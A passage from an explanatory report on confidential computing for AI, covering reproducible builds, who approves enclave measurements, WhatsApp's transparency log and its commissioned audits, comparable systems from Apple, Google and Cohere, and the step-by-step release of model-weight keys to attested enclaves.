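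Computing a value from source depends on the build, the process that turns source code into the program an enclave runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that a build under one party's control can't give the other parties assurance, even if all of them have read the source. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. The program in the enclave handles weights and prompts in plain form, so it could leak either.
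2. Each party treats the others as possible attackers and wants assurance that doesn't rest on their word.
3. By auditing the source, a party can satisfy itself that the program as written doesn't leak its secret.
4. The enclave runs a compiled binary, which may not fully match the source.
5. Whoever controls the build can add a leak to the binary, and the others can't see this from the source.

If the model owner builds the enclave, the bank can't rule out an added function that reveals the bank's prompts. If the bank builds it, the model owner has the same worry about the weights. Attestation doesn't resolve either worry, because it proves which binary is running but doesn't show what the binary contains.

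The premise about handling unencrypted data is hard to dispute, because any inference program has to do it. The argument depends more on the premise of mutual distrust, which a bank might reject. Banks routinely rely on contracts with suppliers, and a supplier caught planting a leak would lose far more than one customer. But that is a reason to trust the supplier, and the enclave was meant to reduce the need for such trust.

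The argument also applies more narrowly than it may seem. A model owner who cares only about its own weights can be satisfied with building the image alone, provided that nobody has broken into its build machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the build environment an extremely attractive target, because malicious code inserted there ends up inside the enclave, next to the decrypted secrets. An honest builder can therefore vouch for a compromised binary without knowing it.

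The premise about source audits is probably the most optimistic. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that records every piece of user data before software in an enclave may send it out. They also wrote a tool that checks parts of the program for ways around the recording. The six blocks of code they checked came to only 184 lines, but the tool had to follow calls into libraries and examine 41,622 statements of the compiler's intermediate code. It finished in under eight minutes, but it doesn't fully verify even the rule about recording before disclosure, and the inference server, vLLM, was outside its scope. Shiina and colleagues have the provider publish the expected measurements, but leave open how users establish that those measurements identify sound software. Users might read the source themselves or rely on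 an outside assessment.

### Testing the remedies

Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer three remedies, and all of them address the gap between source and binary.

The strongest check on the builder is a fully reproducible build. One party builds the program and publishes the binary, and the others build it too, only to compare their result with the published one. If the builder had added something to the binary, the copies would not match bit for bit. If they do match, it no longer matters who built the copy that runs, so the builder has no hidden power.

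Every stage of the build has to be reproducible for this to work. A typical enclave build compiles the program, packs it into a container image, and then turns the container into an enclave image or signs its measurements. A timestamp added at any stage would change the final hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that Bazel, an open-source build system, can produce reproducible images for Google's Confidential Space.

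Even when every party's build matches, malicious code can get in through the compiler or through prebuilt files. If every party uses the same infected compiler, they will all get the same infected binary and agree that it is correct. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that enclave build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Rebuilding with tools from separate sources makes this attack much harder. Prebuilt files, such as a base image, a Python interpreter or a precompiled library, are copied without being compiled, so every party gets identical bytes whether or not they are malicious. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and adding only what the program needs.

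Binary analysis is the fallback when the build isn't reproducible. BinDiff, the suggested tool, finds differences between compiled programs, so a reviewer can compile the source and check where the result differs from the published binary. This could work well if the differences are few and trivial, such as dates and file paths. But the result is a reviewer's judgment rather than the definite match or mismatch that a reproducible build provides, and one altered comparison in a program of many megabytes may be enough to cause a leak. The reviewer also has to repeat the work for each release.

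A build by a third party or an open-source project removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because an independent builder has no use for the bank's prompts. However, the bank still can't see whether the binary matches the source, so it has to trust the new builder instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore expect the outside builder, or the community around the project, to back up the binary with a reproducible build or binary analysis. This means an outside build isn't really a separate remedy, but it does let many parties share the cost. A well-designed enclave program can load many different models and rarely needs to change, so one thorough review could serve every company that uses it, though a break-in at the shared builder would also affect them all.

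For a bank with a few security engineers, the best arrangement is probably a shared open-source loader with a reproducible build that the bank or an auditor it pays has rebuilt. A reproducible build gives very little assurance if nobody outside the company has reproduced it.

### Approving a hash or approving a signer

Once the approver has a trustworthy hash, it can put that hash on the list. It can also approve the builder's signing key and accept any image signed with that key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that packaging for Google's Confidential Space ends with signing the image's measurements, which makes the second approach possible.

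In the notation of the acceptance rule, approving hashes means that A is a finite set that somebody wrote down:

A = {h₁, h₂, …, hₖ}

Approving a signing key K makes A open-ended:

A = {M : K has signed M}

The open-ended set is convenient because it includes images that don't exist yet. The builder can fix a bug overnight, and the repaired image works everywhere by morning. The set also includes every old image the builder signed, even those with known vulnerabilities, unless another rule excludes them. If a thief steals K, everyone who approved the key will immediately accept whatever the thief signs. With a list of hashes, the thief would still have to persuade each approver to add the malicious image.

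WhatsApp's app uses a form of signer approval. Meta builds AMD's root key, minimum firmware versions, required settings and the public signing key of an outside log operator into the app, but no hash of the enclave software. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, so fixed hashes would soon lock out every phone that hadn't updated. Instead, the app accepts an image if the log operator has signed its hash under the label for the right service, which stops a signature for one component from admitting another. The operator's signature shows only that it recorded the hash, not that it reviewed the software, so in effect Meta approves its own images.

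Exact hashes suit model weights better because an owner has few enough enclave images to review each one. The owner can still use the builder's signature as evidence of where an image came from before deciding whether to list its hash.

### Joint approval in the Weight Custody Manifest

Requiring more than one approver is an obvious safeguard against one who is careless, corrupt or hacked. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that applies this requirement to model weights. The specification is still in preview. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE described it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

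The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the measurements of the serving images that may unlock them, along with the evidence the platform must provide. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign it. If the service enforces both signatures, the custodian can't add an image to the list without the builder's signature. This would close the gap in NVIDIA's division of powers, in which the owner defines the measurements and the authority holds them.

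Two valid signatures aren't enough, because an attacker could write a manifest, sign it with two of their own keys and send it with the request. The key broker therefore pins the manifest, meaning it stores the identity of the one manifest it will accept and ignores any policy a caller supplies. Pinning should also block an older manifest with genuine signatures. The signatures establish who agreed, and the pinned identity establishes what they agreed to. The scheme's protection then depends on who has the rights in the key service to change the pin.

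The public demonstration creates a manifest, signs it with a builder key and a custodian key, checks both signatures and pins the result at the broker. The broker releases the key for a request with the approved measurement. It refuses a second request, identical except for one changed measurement, with the stated reason that the measurement is not accepted.

That is the right behaviour, but the demonstration tests very little of what could go wrong. It uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and loads no weights. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the broker and the workload run in a single ordinary Python process. Whoever runs it controls both signing keys, so it does not test whether two organisations would review a measurement independently. The accompanying 91 test cases check the logic against made-up certificate roots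 and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on its own machines, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU and AMD and Intel confidential servers in two clouds. OPAQUE also got identical output from two independent builds of its development kit, across 5,948 files, which suggests that reproducible builds are practical for software of that size. The matching builds give a model builder no assurance about the serving image, a different program that will hold the weights.

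The manifest also lacks the bank's signature, unless the bank is the custodian. Siddique states the purpose directly: "WCM protects the model from the customer." If both signers agreed on an image that records prompts, the manifest would still be valid.

### Any one key, or several

Contrast's manifest lists owner keys, and Edgeless Systems explains that the holder of any one of them can set a new manifest. If the user doesn't supply a key, the software generates one and saves it as a file in the user's working folder. A new manifest can change both the approved measurements and the list of owner keys, so someone who copies that file could use one command to approve a malicious image and lock out the real owners.

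Contrast also has an option to disable updates, which leaves the list of owner keys empty. Nobody can then replace the manifest, and there is no owner key to steal. But if an image listed in the manifest turns out to have a vulnerability, the owner has to set up a new deployment.

How much the rule matters depends on the number of keys. Suppose three people each hold a key, and each key has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. If any one key can approve an image, a thief succeeds unless all three stay safe:

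1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.0588, or about 5.9%

Adding keys has made things worse, since a single key would have failed in only 2% of cases. If approval takes two of the three keys, the thief needs exactly two of them or all three:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.00118, or about 0.12%

That is about fifty times safer, but the owners are more likely to lock themselves out, because keys also get lost when people leave, die or wipe a laptop. Suppose each key also has a 2% chance of loss, again independently.

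| Keys needed to approve | A thief can approve | The owners cannot approve |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 4.0% |

The columns mirror each other because lost keys defeat a strict rule just as stolen keys defeat a loose one. Two of three is a good compromise when both risks are similar. The bottom row applies to a manifest that both a builder and a custodian must sign. Theft is very unlikely to succeed there, but a signature will be unavailable about one time in 25, which could delay an urgent security fix. Each signer would want a backup key, which could also be stolen.

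These figures depend heavily on the keys being compromised independently. Suppose all three holders use the same password manager, and there is a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes all three keys. The risk under two-of-three then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the password manager. Calimero's rule of two approvals from one security team has some of this weakness, since both reviewers work for the same employer and read the same report. Extra signatures protect against a stolen key or a dishonest colleague, but they don't help when every signer makes the same mistake.

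A rule that only counts signatures also makes all keyholders interchangeable. If the model owner, the bank and an outside auditor each held one key, a two-of-three rule would let the owner and the auditor approve an image that the bank had refused. This would not harm the bank if only the weights were at stake. If the image also reads the bank's prompts, the rule should require the bank's signature every time, and the model owner then has to accept that its customer can delay an update.

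## How users and outside reviewers can check the approvals

Someone who uses WhatsApp's AI features is a relying party, because their phone determines whether to send private messages to an enclave. But they had no say in which enclave software is acceptable. Meta wrote, built and approved the software, and a user can't negotiate a contract or send an engineer as the bank could. More people are now in this position. Meta announced Incognito Chat in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026). It runs whole conversations with Meta's assistant on Private Processing, and Meta says nobody, including Meta, can read them.

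Meta tries to assure these users by making it hard for itself to approve anything secretly.

### What the phone checks

WhatsApp's app relies on the signature of an outside log operator, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and has no list of approved hashes. Meta builds into the app Cloudflare's public key, AMD's root key, lists of AMD's revoked intermediate certificates, and the minimum firmware versions and settings.

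A connection then goes as follows:

1. The phone sends a nonce through a relay that another internet company, Fastly, operates. The relay hides the phone's network address from Meta.
2. A program in the enclave generates a new key pair. It also collects a bundle containing the nonce, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signatures for the software and data in the enclave.
3. The program hashes the public key and the bundle, and the AMD processor includes both hashes in its signed report.
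4. The program sends the report, the bundle and the public key to the phone inside a certificate.
5. The phone checks AMD's signature, the nonce, the firmware versions and the settings. It also checks that Cloudflare signed each expected hash recently enough and that Meta hasn't withdrawn any of them.
6. If everything passes, the phone encrypts the request so that only this enclave can read it. If anything fails, the phone closes the connection and sends no messages.

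The hashes in step 3 stop a host from attaching its own key to somebody else's good report, because the key's hash would not match the one AMD's processor had signed.

The phone checks only one enclave itself, the orchestrator, which passes messages on to the enclaves that run the models. The orchestrator checks those, partly by the phone's rules. The phone sends its current time, its minimum firmware versions and the log keys it trusts. The orchestrator uses the later of the two times and, for each firmware component, the higher of the two minimums:

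m = max(m_phone, m_orchestrator)

It also uses a log key only if the phone trusts that key. A newly updated phone can therefore impose stricter requirements on machines it never contacts directly.

All of this depends on the app, which Meta also writes. *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review by the security firm NCC Group (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), notes that the app's source code isn't public and that users must trust Meta's build process to keep malicious behaviour out of it. Meta considers the app publicly available because anyone can take apart the finished program, but the reviewers say verifying it this way would take significant work. To a user, an app that skipped the attestation check would look the same as one that performed it. The app stores probably make it hard for Meta to give one person a special version, but a harmful change sent to everyone would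 arrive like any other update.

### What Meta logs and who can examine it

Meta describes five steps for releasing a new piece of enclave software:

1. Meta archives a copy for researchers.
2. It sends the software's hash to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log with a time and a sequence number, and returns a signature.
4. Meta stores the hash alongside the software.
5. Meta gives the software to researchers once no embargo applies.

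The embargoes exist because vendors often share a security fix privately before they announce the flaw. Publishing an image that contains the fix would help attackers find the flaw. Meta says these embargoes typically last up to 90 days but can run longer.

The log has separate sections, called namespaces, for components. In October 2026 Meta listed twelve, including separate ones for the orchestrator's base image, container and prompts, and one for the language model. This lets researchers follow a single component and lets the phone require that a signature come from the right section.

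Trail of Bits found that phones and enclaves initially ignored the namespace (TOB-WAPI-20, high severity). An engineer could have put a malicious image's hash in a test log that nobody monitored, and phones would have accepted Cloudflare's signature. Meta first limited the app to a set of trusted namespaces. In October 2026, it reported that the phone rejects an orchestrator whose base image has a signature from any other component's namespace.

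Outsiders can't examine everything in the log:

| Type of entry | Who can examine the contents |
|---|---|
| Programs, including base images and containers | Eligible researchers |
| Lists of withdrawn software | Eligible researchers |
| Identities of authorised host machines | Eligible researchers |
| Models | Meta keeps them private |
| System prompts | Meta keeps them private |

Meta says the private entries contain no code. Trail of Bits reported in 2025 that outside firms could examine them under non-disclosure agreements. Everyone else can see that a system prompt has changed but can't read the new one. It also isn't obvious which of the five types covers some namespaces, such as the one for a list of trending topics.

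### What the log makes visible

Suppose an engineer at Meta wants to read one journalist's messages and builds an orchestrator image that copies them out of the enclave. Phones won't connect to it unless Cloudflare has signed its hash, so the engineer has to log the hash. Researchers can then see the entry and ask for the matching software. Meta would have to give them the malicious image or leave a log entry it can't explain.

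The engineer also has to get the journalist's phone to connect to a machine running the bad image. Fastly's relay hides the phone's address, and the phone uses an anonymous token to prove that it is a genuine WhatsApp client. Meta's system therefore chooses a machine without information that identifies the user. The engineer would probably have to run the bad image on many machines and collect many people's messages, which makes discovery more likely.

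The log makes a secret or targeted release discoverable but doesn't prevent one. Meta can put an image into service before researchers receive it. An image with an embargoed fix may stay unpublished for three months, while base images expire after a few weeks. A malicious image could therefore start running, collect messages and expire before any outsider could examine it. In the meantime, its log entry would look the same as one for a legitimate image under embargo.

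Trail of Bits judged the system by "eventual transparency", a standard under which malicious code may run as long as somebody is likely to discover it later. It recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. If an embargo made that impossible, it recommended that Meta pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish a verdict. Meta's white paper still gives only a typical delay for embargoed images.

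Nor would Cloudflare refuse the engineer's image, since it records hashes without judging the code behind them.

### One log keeper and no Merkle tree

Meta's white paper says in a footnote that the log is "a simple log maintained by a third party" and not a ledger based on a Merkle tree. The difference affects how easily outsiders can tell whether someone has rewritten the record.

In a Merkle tree, the log keeper hashes the entries in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Someone who saved last month's root can ask for proof that today's log still contains all of last month's entries unchanged. For a log with a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20.

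Cloudflare instead gives each of Meta's entries a number, called an epoch, and signs each one separately. Trail of Bits warned in finding TOB-WAPI-27 that Cloudflare could show one researcher a hash for epoch X today and show another researcher a different hash for the same epoch next year. Both hashes would have valid signatures, so the researchers would notice the change only by comparing their records epoch by epoch. This would take many comparisons, because the list of withdrawn software alone gets about 2,900 new entries a year.

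Trail of Bits suggested linking each epoch to the one before:

d(X+1) = SHA256( d(X) || T(X+1) )

T(X+1) is the hash of the new entry, d(X) is the running value after epoch X, and SHA256 is a standard hash function. Measured boot computes its register values the same way. If two researchers have the same latest value, they know their whole histories match.

Trail of Bits rated the issue as informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of its review. Meta left the issue open. It replied that any attack would require two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would not depend on trusting one third party. This is a good answer to the threat of a rogue employee at Meta, but a less convincing one to the threat of a government that could secretly order both companies, which are American, to cooperate.

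WhatsApp users can gather some evidence themselves by turning on a setting that records what their phone sent to Private Processing, along with the attestation report, AMD's certificates, and Cloudflare's signature, namespace and epoch. If two users had different hashes for the same namespace and epoch, they could show that somebody had rewritten the log. The setting is off by default, so most people won't have a record when they need one.

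### Whether anybody will look

A public log is a deterrent only if people read it, and few WhatsApp users will ever export a report. A researcher who wants to follow the base images has to examine a new one about every week, usually without pay, and will nearly always find nothing wrong.

The usual reply is that an attacker can't know who will inspect the image. The log entry remains, so a researcher could examine an archived copy years later with better tools. Meta also offers rewards for reporting flaws in Private Processing, which gives at least some researchers a reason to look for them.

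How good this reply is depends on how long the attack lasts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a backdoor in any one weekly release, independently of the other releases. If the backdoor stays in place for a year, the chance of discovery is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93, or 93%

If it is present in only three releases, the chance is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14, or 14%

The first figure is probably too high, because reviewers who miss a backdoor once will often miss it again. Even so, the log should deter a company from a long-term policy of spying on its users much better than it deters one employee from a brief attack. Both figures depend on that 5%, which would be much lower if outsiders found the images hard to understand.

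### Images that outsiders cannot rebuild

Trail of Bits rated this difficulty a high-severity problem (TOB-WAPI-18). Outsiders could not reproduce Meta's enclave images from source code, so they had to look for malicious behaviour in compiled programs, where changing a single instruction could create a backdoor.

At the time of the review, Meta's developers compiled the boot loader by hand and kept it in internal storage. The boot loader compares the hashes of the kernel and its start-up files with expected values. Trail of Bits described how a developer could replace it with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of each hash instead of all 32. The developer would slip this version into an ordinary release, and Meta would log the new measurement. The image would pass its tests, because genuine files match on all 32 bytes, including the first 4.

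The developer then writes malicious start-up files and keeps changing some unimportant bytes until the first 4 bytes of the hash match. Four bytes are 32 bits, so this takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts. At a million attempts a second, that takes about 72 minutes on average. The developer then controls an enclave whose measurement is in the public log, and can use it to read users' messages. Matching all 32 bytes of the hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which no computer could make.

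Trail of Bits thought it highly unlikely that anyone, including Meta's own security engineers, would ever discover such a change. It advised Meta to require two people from different teams to publish any hash, one responsible for the change and one to confirm that the hash came from an automatic build.

Meta has since automated its builds. Each program in the image now comes from version-controlled source code or appears in a list of expected checksums. This makes it much easier for Meta to catch a dishonest employee, but it doesn't help outsiders much because they still can't rebuild the images. Trail of Bits marked the finding as partly resolved and wrote in April 2026 that full reproducibility remained difficult.

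Meta lets researchers inspect its programs and run them in conditions close to production. These checks would probably expose an image that sends messages to an unknown address. They would not expose the altered boot loader unless somebody tested it with start-up files whose hash only partly matched.

### The two commissioned audits

Before launch, Meta let two security firms see source code that the public can't. One of them, Trail of Bits, assigned six consultants, who spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025. They spent two of those weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They assumed the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. They later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes.

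They found 28 issues:

| Outcome | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left open | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All issues | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

The two high-severity issues that Meta only partly resolved both limit what outsiders can check. One is the lack of reproducible images. The other is that a phone can verify that an enclave runs on a genuine AMD chip, but not that the chip belongs to Meta. Meta now logs the certificate of each chip it uses. Outsiders can check the log for chips known to be compromised, but they can't confirm that the rest are sound.

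A smaller finding, TOB-WAPI-23, was that the enclave's main service started even if verification of Cloudflare's signatures for models and prompts failed at startup. The user had no way to notice. Meta fixed this, and tests confirmed that the service no longer starts when verification fails.

NCC Group's review was about twice as large. Bakos Lang and colleagues report that specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI security spent 115 person-days on it in the first half of 2025 and made 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk finding unfixed because it planned further development. One of the most notable findings, which Meta fixed, was that a host could attach extra network connections to an enclave, through which private data might leave.

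The two firms sometimes found the same problem but judged its importance differently. Both noticed that phones would accept an old enclave image indefinitely, even after researchers had found vulnerabilities in it. Trail of Bits classed this as informational, while Bakos Lang and colleagues put it among their three most notable findings. The number of high-severity findings therefore depends partly on how each firm rates severity, so ranking two systems by these counts would be a mistake.

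Both audits also describe the system as it was in early 2025. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code they read may differ from the code Meta launched, and Meta has replaced its base image many times since. Trail of Bits commented on a plan to put the enclaves' applications in containers but did not review the implementation, and by October 2026 Private Processing ran its services in containers. Neither firm examined Cloudflare's side of the log.

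A phone checks for Cloudflare's signature, not an auditor's, so it can't verify whether either firm examined the image it is connecting to. The audits are good evidence that Meta's engineers took the design seriously and fixed most of the problems the firms found, but users still depend on Meta for the image running today. Bakos Lang and colleagues say that users must trust the company not to put malicious behaviour in the closed-source parts, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. They recommend making the whole system open source, with reproducible builds.

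### Apple, Google and Cohere

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It ran only on Apple's own chips until June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would move to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google hosts these machines but doesn't approve what they run. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so on this point an Apple user is in the same position as a WhatsApp user.

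Apple makes it easier than Meta does for outsiders to check its approvals. It says it will publish all the programs for public inspection, whereas Meta gives them to eligible researchers. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone using its research tools can list the releases, download the matching programs, run the server software in a virtual machine, and verify that the log is consistent. Those tools cover the original system, and Apple has promised similar ones for the version on Google Cloud. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any mechanism for loading extra software into a running server to give staff more access. Without that rule, the servers might run software that Apple hadn't published.

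Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, it bases attestation on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough to fake a report. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs its Gemini models on the company's own chips. At its launch in November 2025, Google said that an external auditor had validated the design, and it promised more transparency and attestation mechanisms to allow deeper independent verification. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), reviewed selected parts of the system, including the cryptography of Google's transparency log. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found three issues in how Google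 had implemented attestation, as well as a timing leak that could identify users in some conditions. Google considered the leak low risk. At launch, outsiders had to rely more on an auditor's findings than they do with Apple.

Cohere sells to companies, which can do more checking than an individual phone user. On AMD hardware, its proxy runs inside the customer's network and checks the processor's evidence against expected measurements, which Cohere publishes as signed policies in a public repository. The proxy installs a policy only after checking a signature that links the policy to the official release process and to Rekor, a public transparency log. Trail of Bits had suggested Rekor to Meta as an existing system to consider.

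Cohere also says its enclave software is open source and builds reproducibly. A customer, or an auditor it hires, can rebuild the image and check whether the measurements match the policy. If a boot loader compared only 4 bytes, the reviewer could see that in the source code, or would find that the rebuilt image did not match. This check is the main thing missing from WhatsApp's system.

On Intel hardware, Intel's attestation service does the comparison. Its token identifies the policy Intel used and includes the policy's hash, so the customer can check that Intel applied the published policy. Intel can also supply proof that its service was running unmodified software inside its own enclaves.

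Cohere's release process still decides which measurements are acceptable, and the proxy fetches new policies from it. A customer that wanted to approve releases itself would have to hold back each new policy until somebody had rebuilt the image. Probably few customers will do that for every update, but one careful customer could warn the rest.

### What a regulator or evaluator could do

A public body could examine the parts that companies keep private. It could read Meta's system prompts, hash them, and confirm that the hashes match those in the log. Firms under contract to Meta can already do this, but a public body wouldn't depend on Meta for contracts.

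An evaluator would learn very little from reading a model's weights, so it would have to test the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol for this in *Attestable Audits* and tried a prototype on Meta's Llama 3.1. The model's owner and the auditor run the auditor's tests on the model inside an enclave, which protects the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the owner. The enclave then signs the result, and users can later verify that they are dealing with the model that passed.

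A protocol like this could let users see how a private model performed on tests, by attaching a signed result to the model's hash. At present, they can learn from the hash only that Meta has logged some model. The enclave would still need a review, because a model can pass every safety test while the software around it copies prompts to a disk. Somebody also has to approve the measurement of the enclave that runs the tests.

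A more powerful role would be to require the evaluator's signature on every image. The set of images that a phone accepts would then be

A = {M : the log keeper has signed M and the evaluator has signed M}

Under this rule, an evaluator could block an image but could not, acting alone, get one accepted. That restriction matters if the evaluator belongs to a government, since governments sometimes want to read messages. Trail of Bits included attackers with legal authority to demand surveillance among the threats to WhatsApp's system.

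Reviewing every release before signing it would take considerable engineering time. Trail of Bits needed 12 engineer-weeks for its first review. If checking the changes in each weekly release took a tenth of that, the evaluator would need more than one full-time engineer for a single company's product. Urgent security fixes would also have to wait for the signature, leaving users on software with a known vulnerability. The evaluator could review urgent fixes after release, but its signature on those releases would add little to what the log already offers.

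Auditing the process would cost less than auditing each release. Apple (2026) published an audit report of this kind with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covering Apple's controls over provisioning Private Cloud Compute from May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit can cover a whole year of work, including servers and releases that no outsider examined individually, but users can't learn from it whether a particular hash belongs to sound software.

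No law or official standard appears to specify who approves reference values yet. RFC 9334 leaves the choice open, and the European Union's AI Act has no rule about it. Companies therefore decide for themselves how much of the approval to share. A regulator could, without reading code, set a maximum delay between logging an image and publishing it, and require companies to let outsiders rebuild what they publish.

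## How a key is released to an enclave, step by step

In the opening example, the encrypted weights are already on the bank's server, and the model owner's key service holds what is needed to decrypt them. The enclave and the service must exchange a few messages over a network that the bank controls. After the exchange, the approved enclave should be the only place at the bank where the key is available.

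### Two keys for one set of weights

The model owner encrypts the weights once, before delivery, with a random data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, which stays in the key service. This is envelope encryption, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as the common case for model weights. If Enc(k, x) means "x encrypted under key k", the owner produces two things:

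encrypted weights = Enc(data key, weights)

wrapped key = Enc(wrapping key, data key)

The bank can store both the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, since neither can be used without the wrapping key. When the enclave starts, it sends the wrapped key to the service, which unwraps it and returns the data key. Only a few dozen bytes cross the network, although the weights may take up a terabyte.

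An owner could store the data key itself in the service, but the second layer lets one well-guarded key protect many data keys. To change the wrapping key, the owner re-encrypts only the small data keys and doesn't have to re-encrypt the weights at each customer's site.

New data keys take almost no effort to generate, so the owner can use a different one for each model version or customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two reasons not to reuse keys heavily. Whoever steals a key can read everything encrypted with it. Ciphers also have limits on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and model weights are large enough to reach those limits.

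AES-GCM, a widely used cipher mode, can encrypt at most about 2³⁶ bytes, or 69 gigabytes, in one message. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each therefore needs at least 15 messages, each with its own starting value. If the owner used the same starting value twice under one key, anyone with both ciphertexts could work out how the two plaintexts differ. Encrypting each new model version under the old key adds more chances of repeating a starting value.

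### The four messages

*KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification for how an enclave communicates with Trustee's key service, divides the exchange into a request, a challenge, an attestation and a response. Products differ in the details but share this core. Below, n is the nonce, pk and sk are the public and private keys of a temporary key pair, and H is a hash function.

Before the exchange, software on the host starts the enclave and gives it the encrypted weights and the wrapped key. Then:

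1. Enclave → service: a request, stating what kind of enclave it is
2. Service → enclave: n
3. Enclave → service: pk, the wrapped key, and the signed report R
4. Service → enclave: Enc(pk, data key)

Most of the work happens between the second and third messages. The enclave generates the key pair and keeps sk in its protected memory. It then asks the processor for a report:

R = Sign(chip's key, [ M, v, s, H(n || pk) ])

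M, v and s are the measurement, firmware versions and settings from the acceptance rule. The last item goes into a field that software in the enclave can fill with any data. On Intel TDX this field is 64 bytes long, enough for a hash but too short for many public keys. The service issued n and received pk, so it can compute the hash itself and compare it with the one in the field.

After the fourth message, the enclave uses sk to recover the data key and decrypts the weights. On a server with GPUs, it usually encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an arrangement in which the GPU receives the key directly, and the main processor only passes along data that it can't read.

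All four messages travel over HTTPS, the encryption that websites use. HTTPS lets the enclave confirm that it has reached the real key service, but the service can't use it to check what is connecting to it. The Trustee specification therefore requires the service to encrypt the secret to pk as well.

The enclave needs the key service's public key beforehand, and the specification leaves open how the enclave gets it. If the enclave has the wrong public key, a fake key service still couldn't produce the owner's data key, but it could send a key for its own weights. The enclave would then run a stranger's model on the bank's prompts. Putting the real service's public key inside the measured image prevents this.

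An enclave often needs several secrets, and a full exchange for each would slow it down. After one successful exchange, Trustee gives the enclave a session cookie and a signed token, and the enclave can present either one to request more secrets. Trustee still encrypts every secret to the enclave's public key, so somebody who steals the cookie gets only ciphertext. The processor doesn't sign a new report for these later requests, so they depend on older evidence.

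### What each check prevents

Before sending the fourth message, the service or its verifier makes several checks, each against a different kind of cheating.

| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| The report's signature leads back to the chip maker's root key | An ordinary program that imitates an enclave |
| The chip maker has revoked none of the certificates | A signing key that the maker knows to be compromised |
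| The hash in the report equals H(n \|\| pk) | An old report, or one made for somebody else's key |
| The measurement is on the approved list | Altered or unapproved software |
| Firmware versions meet their minimums | Firmware with known holes |
| Settings are as required | A host that reads the enclave's memory through a debugger |
| The release policy allows this secret for this enclave | An approved enclave that asks for another enclave's key |

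The debugging check is easy to leave out because developers need debugging while they build the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably decrypt them outside an enclave too.

Trustee applies two policies before releasing a key. According to *Architecture*, a page of its documentation, a hardware-specific verifier first checks the signature and extracts the claims. An attestation policy compares the claims with reference values and puts the result in a token. The key service then uses a second policy to decide whether the token is good enough for the requested secret, so an enclave can pass attestation and still not get the key.

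By default, Trustee refuses to release secrets to anyone who hasn't presented valid evidence. NVIDIA's *Attestation* uses this to test a new installation. An engineer uses an ordinary computer to request a secret, and a refusal means the system works. The request contains fake evidence from a "sample" enclave type, which the protocol reserves for testing. A live service whose policy accepted that type could release its keys to any program.

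### One accepted request and two refused ones

Suppose the bank's enclave starts on Monday and requests the model key. The administrator later tries to get the key for an ordinary program, first by replaying Monday's recorded messages and then by using a real enclave. The nonces in the table are invented and shortened.

| | Monday's enclave | Replayed report | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce issued by the service | 81c4 | e90b | 3a77 |
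| Public key sent to the service | pk_A | pk_A | pk_X |
| Hash in the signed report | H(81c4 \|\| pk_A) | H(81c4 \|\| pk_A) | H(3a77 \|\| pk_B) |
| Hash computed by the service | H(81c4 \|\| pk_A) | H(e90b \|\| pk_A) | H(3a77 \|\| pk_X) |
| Result | Key released | Refused | Refused |

On Monday the hashes match, the other checks pass, and the service sends Enc(pk_A, data key).

The replay fails because the service has issued a new nonce, while the recorded report contains the old one. The administrator can't correct the hash, since the chip's signature covers it.

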